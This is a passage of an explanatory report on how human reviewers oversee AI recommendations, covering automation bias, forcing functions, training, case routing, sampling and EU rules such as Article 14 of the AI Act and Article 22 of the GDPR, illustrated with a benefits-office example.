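One more point of correct acceptance adds 0.75 points of accuracy, while one more point of the catch rate (*c*) adds only 0.25. A group therefore stays on the same contour if it gains one point of correct acceptance and loses three points of catch rate. From the top row to the bottom, correct acceptance rose by 9.6 points and the catch rate fell by 8.4, so accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. The catch rate could have fallen by almost 29 points before the gain in accuracy disappeared.

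The change in behaviour improved accuracy, but it would have done more harm than good if a missed error were more than about 3.4 times as bad as a false override. All four groups also scored below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting every piece of advice.

Taken separately from the explanations, the component assessments raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the catch rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. That fall is barely statistically significant, and a comparison across all four groups found no clear difference in catch rate. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that component assessments didn't help people catch errors than that they made people miss more of them.

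Nearly all of the change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed. For those cars, the catch rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0% when participants could see the agreement. When the assessments disagreed, participants behaved almost the same whether or not they could see the disagreement.

Participants seem to have treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation. But both came from the same AI model, which can make the same mistake twice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers. In this experiment it was no evidence, since the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants could also learn from the component assessments and explanations how the AI had reached its verdict, but they learned nothing new about the car.

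*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests showing component assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. This could help if conflicts predict errors, which an office could check by comparing the system's error rates on files where its assessments conflict and files where they agree.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an online experiment and analysed the answers of 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

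Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the three forcing measures, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The measures produced similar results, so the researchers combined them.

| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with a forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
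| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing measures made people much more accurate on meals where the AI was wrong, but no more accurate overall. The figures imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, a five-point loss on those meals cancels a 15-point gain on the others, which is most of the 19-point gain the measures produced.

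Still, people seem to have become slightly better at telling the AI's wrong suggestions from its right ones, since they rejected 16 percentage points more of the wrong ones but only about five points more of the right ones. People without any AI got 49% of the same ingredients right, so the forcing measures recovered less than half of the accuracy that the others had lost to wrong advice.

Participants rated the AI as more complex when it came with a forcing measure, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to gain most from the forcing measures, though they liked them less than immediate advice. On meals where the AI was wrong, the share of these participants who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

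Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In the rearrest experiment reanalysed by Guo and colleagues, people who made their own prediction first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow. Getting people to think harder can also fail when no AI is involved. According to PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), a randomised trial found that a debiasing exercise did not make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, even though the physicians believed it worked.

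Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may matter most when people are in a hurry. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. In an experiment with 316 participants, those under time pressure were quicker when they saw the AI's advice before answering, but they also accepted more of its wrong advice. Participants without time pressure did not show this pattern.

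Hurried offices also have the least time to spare. A 30-second wait on each of 400 files would take up three hours and 20 minutes of the caseworker's day. An office could instead ask for a first answer on only some files. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted a lot of wrong advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, and their exploratory results suggest that these are the people to slow down.

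If caseworkers decided a random sample of 20 of the 400 files before seeing the recommendation, the office would also learn what they would have done alone, which it can't tell from their final decisions.

### Training on the system's mistakes

Letting people see a system go wrong is more effective than telling them it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's failures in training were later less complacent, checking more of the information they needed to verify its advice. The sample was too small to estimate precisely how many more errors people would catch after such training.

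More checking is a better sign of improved judgement than more overriding, because a reviewer who checks learns something about the case. If she finds that the system misread a payslip, she can override that recommendation without becoming more suspicious of the rest. But checking takes time, and the effect of training may fade after hundreds of recommendations without an error. An office would probably have to repeat the training, and could use seeded cases as practice if it told reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed.

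Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's biases in experiments set in a medical context. But the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning that it could make mistakes. A general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so an office should check whether it also makes reviewers reject more of the right ones.

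Information about where a system is weak could be more useful. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone, and the others saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some of these groups also learned the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. The researchers produced this last figure by training a second, simpler model to predict when the AI would be wrong.

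Participants made better predictions when they had any of this information about the AI's performance. Both the confidence scores and the accuracy figures for similar people helped them judge when to follow the AI, and the accuracy figures seemed to help slightly more. The information helped even though the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with misleadingly high figures.

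Participants also did ten practice rounds and found out after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the figures were. Caseworkers often lack these advantages, but an office could give them similar help by displaying the system's record on each kind of file. A caseworker who saw "98% right on renewals" on one file and "62% right on new applications" on the next would have a reason to treat them differently. The office would have to update these figures when the rules or the software changed, because old figures could mislead her.

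### Letting people adjust the output

Letting reviewers adjust an algorithm's output may help when they reject too much good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more likely to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, and forecast better as a result. Permission to make small adjustments was enough, and allowing larger ones made little difference to how many people chose the algorithm. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, though not necessarily a lot of it.

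Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts is a small concession if the adjustments are limited. If a person can move each forecast by at most two points, her adjustments can't add more than two points to its error. When the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, getting her to use it reduces error by far more than that.

The same limit prevents her from correcting a large mistake. If the system has counted an applicant's salary twice, the caseworker needs to halve the income figure, and a 2% change isn't enough. Allowing small adjustments reduces algorithm aversion but doesn't make reviewers better at finding errors. It also doesn't suit yes/no decisions, which have no middle values. An office could let the caseworker adjust a monthly payment within limits, but it would still need to let her reverse the whole decision when she finds a serious error.

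### Sending people the right cases

An office can also improve results without changing its reviewers, by giving them only the files on which their judgement improves decisions. Suppose the benefits office handles 500 renewals and 500 new applications, with the same accuracy on each as before, and the caseworker overrides only on strong suspicion (*c* is 40% and *f* is 1% for both types of file).

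| | Renewals | New applications |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 10 | 190 |
| Errors she catches | 4 | 76 |
| Correct recommendations she reverses | about 5 | about 3 |
| Effect on right decisions | about −1 | about +73 |

The office can stop reviewing renewals without losing accuracy, which would give the caseworker twice as long for each new application. If the extra time raised her catch rate on new applications from 40% to 50% without more false overrides, she would get another 19 files right.

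The result depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error on a renewal is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false override, her review of renewals does some good, but the same hours would almost certainly do more good on new applications in this case. To decide where to spend those hours, the office needs separate estimates of *c* and *f* for each kind of file, which it can get from seeded cases.

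Another option is to keep the human reviewer but withhold the AI's advice in some cases. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting reoffending, in which people did better overall when they saw the AI's recommendation only in cases where it was more likely to be right than they were. In a benefits office, this could mean hiding the recommendation on the kinds of application that caseworkers judge better than the system. Caseworkers then couldn't follow the system's mistakes on those applications or start from its answer.

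Selective advice might lead a caseworker to examine each recommendation less closely. In the alien puzzles, participants without time pressure accepted more wrong advice when the AI helped with only some of the puzzles than when it helped with all of them. If the office shows only advice that is very likely to be right, less scrutiny will do little harm on most files, but the caseworker may miss more of the remaining errors.

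Dividing cases this way requires knowing in advance who handles which cases better. Xu and colleagues found that confidence alone may not show this. A better basis is a difference the office has measured, such as the one between renewals and new applications.

### Should a person review the case anyway?

Some people would keep a reviewer even if she didn't make decisions more accurate, because they think someone should be accountable for them. A family that is refused support may want a person who can explain the refusal and answer for it. A named reviewer also gives managers and courts someone to question.

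But a reviewer who hasn't read the file can't explain the decision, and according to former employees, the doctors who signed Cigna's bulk denials hadn't read the files. Holding a caseworker responsible for errors she had 72 seconds to find also shifts blame away from the people who chose the system and set her workload. The office could instead name the manager who decided that renewals need no review, and give every refused family the right to a hearing with someone who has time to read the file and the power to change the decision.

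Reviewers might also notice when conditions change. Last year's tests are weak evidence of a system's accuracy after benefit rules change or an update introduces a fault. In Allegheny County, hotline staff overrode many of the tool's wrong labels but followed most of them. If an office removes its reviewers, there may be nobody left to notice such a fault.

Carefully reviewing a small random sample can reveal a rise in the system's error rate better than hurriedly reviewing every file. A caseworker who spends 72 seconds on each of 400 files could instead spend nearly ten minutes on each of 50. Suppose she finds every error in those 50 files, and the office investigates whenever she finds three or more. If the system's error rate is normally 1%, this would cause a false alarm on about 1.4% of days. If the rate jumped to 10%, the office would have an 89% chance of noticing on the first day.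 Caseworkers who decided the sampled files without seeing the system's recommendations would also keep practising the skills they need to recognise a mistake.

However, sampling mainly protects families whose files arrive after the office has found the fault. On the day the error rate jumps to 10%, the system gets 40 of the 400 files wrong. A caseworker who reviewed them all and caught 40% of the errors would save 16 families from a wrong decision, while one who examined 50 at random would find about five errors. The office therefore has good reason to keep reviewing files before decisions take effect when a mistake is hard to undo, such as a refusal that leaves a family homeless. If it can correct a payment the following week, sampling is usually a better use of the caseworker's day.

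## What does the law require of human reviewers?

In the European Union, an office that wants to replace full review with sampling has to check whether the law allows it. The AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement, and the Digital Services Act similarly restricts automated decisions on complaints about removed posts. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

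### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses include some in education, credit scoring and public services, so the housing support system would normally count. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

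| Overseers must be able to | For example, in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that it is far less accurate on new applications than on renewals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Notice that they have begun to accept recommendations out of habit |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a "high confidence" label means |
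| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Pay a family that the system would refuse |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halt it when it starts to misread payslips |

The article describes automation bias as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency. This is a modest demand, since learning about the bias only partly protected Skitka's students from it.

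The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation may work better than the shared monitoring that didn't help Skitka's pairs, especially if the second person doesn't know the first one's decision.

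According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A caseworker with 72 seconds per file arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

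### Does the Act mention under-reliance?

The EU AI Act doesn't name under-reliance or algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the only psychological bias it names, and the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why, according to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Article 14 may still help indirectly, because an overseer who understands the system and interprets its output correctly should also reject good advice less often.

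Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to mistakes that shift power to a machine. But a provider that wants to be safe under Article 14 could encourage people to doubt the system too much, which would harm the deployer and the people it makes decisions about. In the worked example with the 90%-accurate system, a warning that made the caseworker act on weaker suspicion would lower her accuracy.

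### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that bought its system in 2026 could have until 2030 to comply, while a private lender with an unchanged system might never have to.

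The same regulation weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary training.

### When a human step is too slight to count

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A benefits office that wanted to automate its refusals would probably need such a law.

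Europe's data protection authorities drafted guidelines in 2017 stating that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in Privacy International, 2017). IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

*Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, sets out what regulators look for in human oversight. Oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added. A caseworker who sees only a name and a recommendation would fail this test, even if she had full power to override the recommendation.

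The guidelines also distinguished loan decisions made by a person who has seen an automatically produced profile from those made by an algorithm and sent to the applicant without any meaningful human input. They classed only the second kind as solely automated. Privacy International asked the authorities to strengthen this part of the guidance, and a later court case showed how hard the distinction is to draw.

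*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that it only did preparatory work and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

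The Court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports. It worried that counting only the bank's act as a decision would leave a gap in protection and create a risk of circumventing Article 22, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

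Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even where the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. An office could then meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still break Article 22. This reading is plausible, but the Court's concern about a gap arose because the case involved three parties, the agency, the bank and the customer. Where one office both runs the system and makes the decision, that gap doesn't arise, and a court might ask only whether the caseworker's review was meaningful.

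The phrase "in almost all cases" is hard to apply because careful staff may also follow an excellent system almost every time, so a low override rate doesn't prove that the system decides. To show that its reviewers really decide, an office would need other evidence, such as logs of which documents they opened and results from seeded cases.

### Can awareness of a bias be a legal duty?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that authorities can easily enforce the duty on automation bias, partly because the Act puts it on the provider, while the deployer controls many of the causes. A provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but it can't give caseworkers fewer files or less tiring shifts. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the deployer's duty to choose competent and trained overseers should include making them aware of the bias.

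Awareness is also a state of mind, which courts can establish, as they do with criminal intent, but a provider could claim that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be *effective*. On their reading, evidence that automation bias occurred could help show that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

Someone would then have to prove that automation bias occurred. One wrong decision is rarely enough proof, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Recreating the review as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on psychologists, who could examine the warnings reviewers received or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

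For some decisions, nobody can say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a company uses AI to choose candidates for interview. The provider's fairness rule is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the shortlist breaks the rule. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer could reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law also doesn't require the reviewer to follow the provider's rule. If she approves the shortlist, it is unclear whether she has over-relied on the system.

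These objections are strong against punishing a company for one bad decision, but weaker against regularly testing decisions that have a right answer, such as whether an income is above the limit. An office can test those decisions with seeded cases (planted cases whose answers are already known), without having to prove what anyone was thinking.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act refer to the current state of research. The reference would cover all relevant biases, including algorithm aversion, and ideally bind deployers as well as providers. Standards are easier to update than the Act, although industry may have too much influence over them. Providers would also have to rely on research that currently has conflicting results on explanations and few studies of reviewers at work.

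The Act also has a gap that better standards wouldn't close. A provider can decide for itself that a system in one of the Annex III areas isn't high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may let such a system sway the decision anyway, even though Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The exception excludes systems that profile people, so a tool that scores individual applicants should rarely qualify.

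### Checklists or experiments?

An inspector could use a checklist to check whether an office complies. Langer and colleagues give sample items, such as whether the overseer has learned about her tendency to overtrust AI and whether the system has a stop button. They warn that such a list could be extended indefinitely, since it might also cover the overseer's skills or maximum shift length. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

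An experiment would test overseers as they work with the system for a set period. It could also compare two designs, such as different explanations, to see which helps them more. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the test, for example after each update or change of staff, and small firms may be unable to afford the testing.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it would miss the most worrying case, an office with perfect paperwork whose reviewers catch no mistakes. It would be better to choose offices for experiments by the harm their mistakes could do, and to use checklists for what an inspector can verify directly, such as whether there is a stop button or whether the workload is 400 files a day.

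The experiment also needs a pass mark, which the Act doesn't provide. A test based only on Article 14's wording about over-reliance might measure just the catch rate. The office should also have to count false overrides and show that review does more good than harm.

### Green's objection

Better tests may show that people can't do what the law requires of them. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they usually can't. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that the evidence doesn't show people have. He also thinks the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and for vendors and agencies to escape responsibility when those systems go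 wrong.

Suppose families complain that the housing support system is wrong on 38% of new applications. The office can reply that a caseworker reviews every one, even if she has only 72 seconds for each. This reply makes the system look acceptable without improving it, and when a wrongful refusal is discovered, the office can blame her. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher whom Andrews interviewed in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

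Green would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Before signing a contract, the benefits office would have to test its caseworkers on realistic files, in the time they would have on the job.

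Green is right that a duty to review can hide a bad system, but his claim that people cannot oversee these systems is too sweeping. The hotline staff in Allegheny County and the law students who checked default judgments both caught some of their tools' mistakes. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task and on the time and information they have.

The best argument for keeping the duty is that approval in advance can't cover everything that happens later, such as a faulty update or a new fact that only the caseworker learns. Somebody then needs the power to reverse the decision or stop the system. A legal duty also gives people something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna, for example, would have a much weaker case if California law did not reserve refusals on medical grounds for health professionals.

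Keeping the duty is compatible with Green's proposal, since he would still allow human oversight where evidence supports it. The AI Act already partly follows this approach by directing oversight particularly at risks that remain after providers have met its other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. But it doesn't require a public vote or a test of the deployer's own reviewers. If a benefits office ran such a test and its caseworkers missed most of the errors, it could give them more time, send them only the riskiest files or decide not to use the system.
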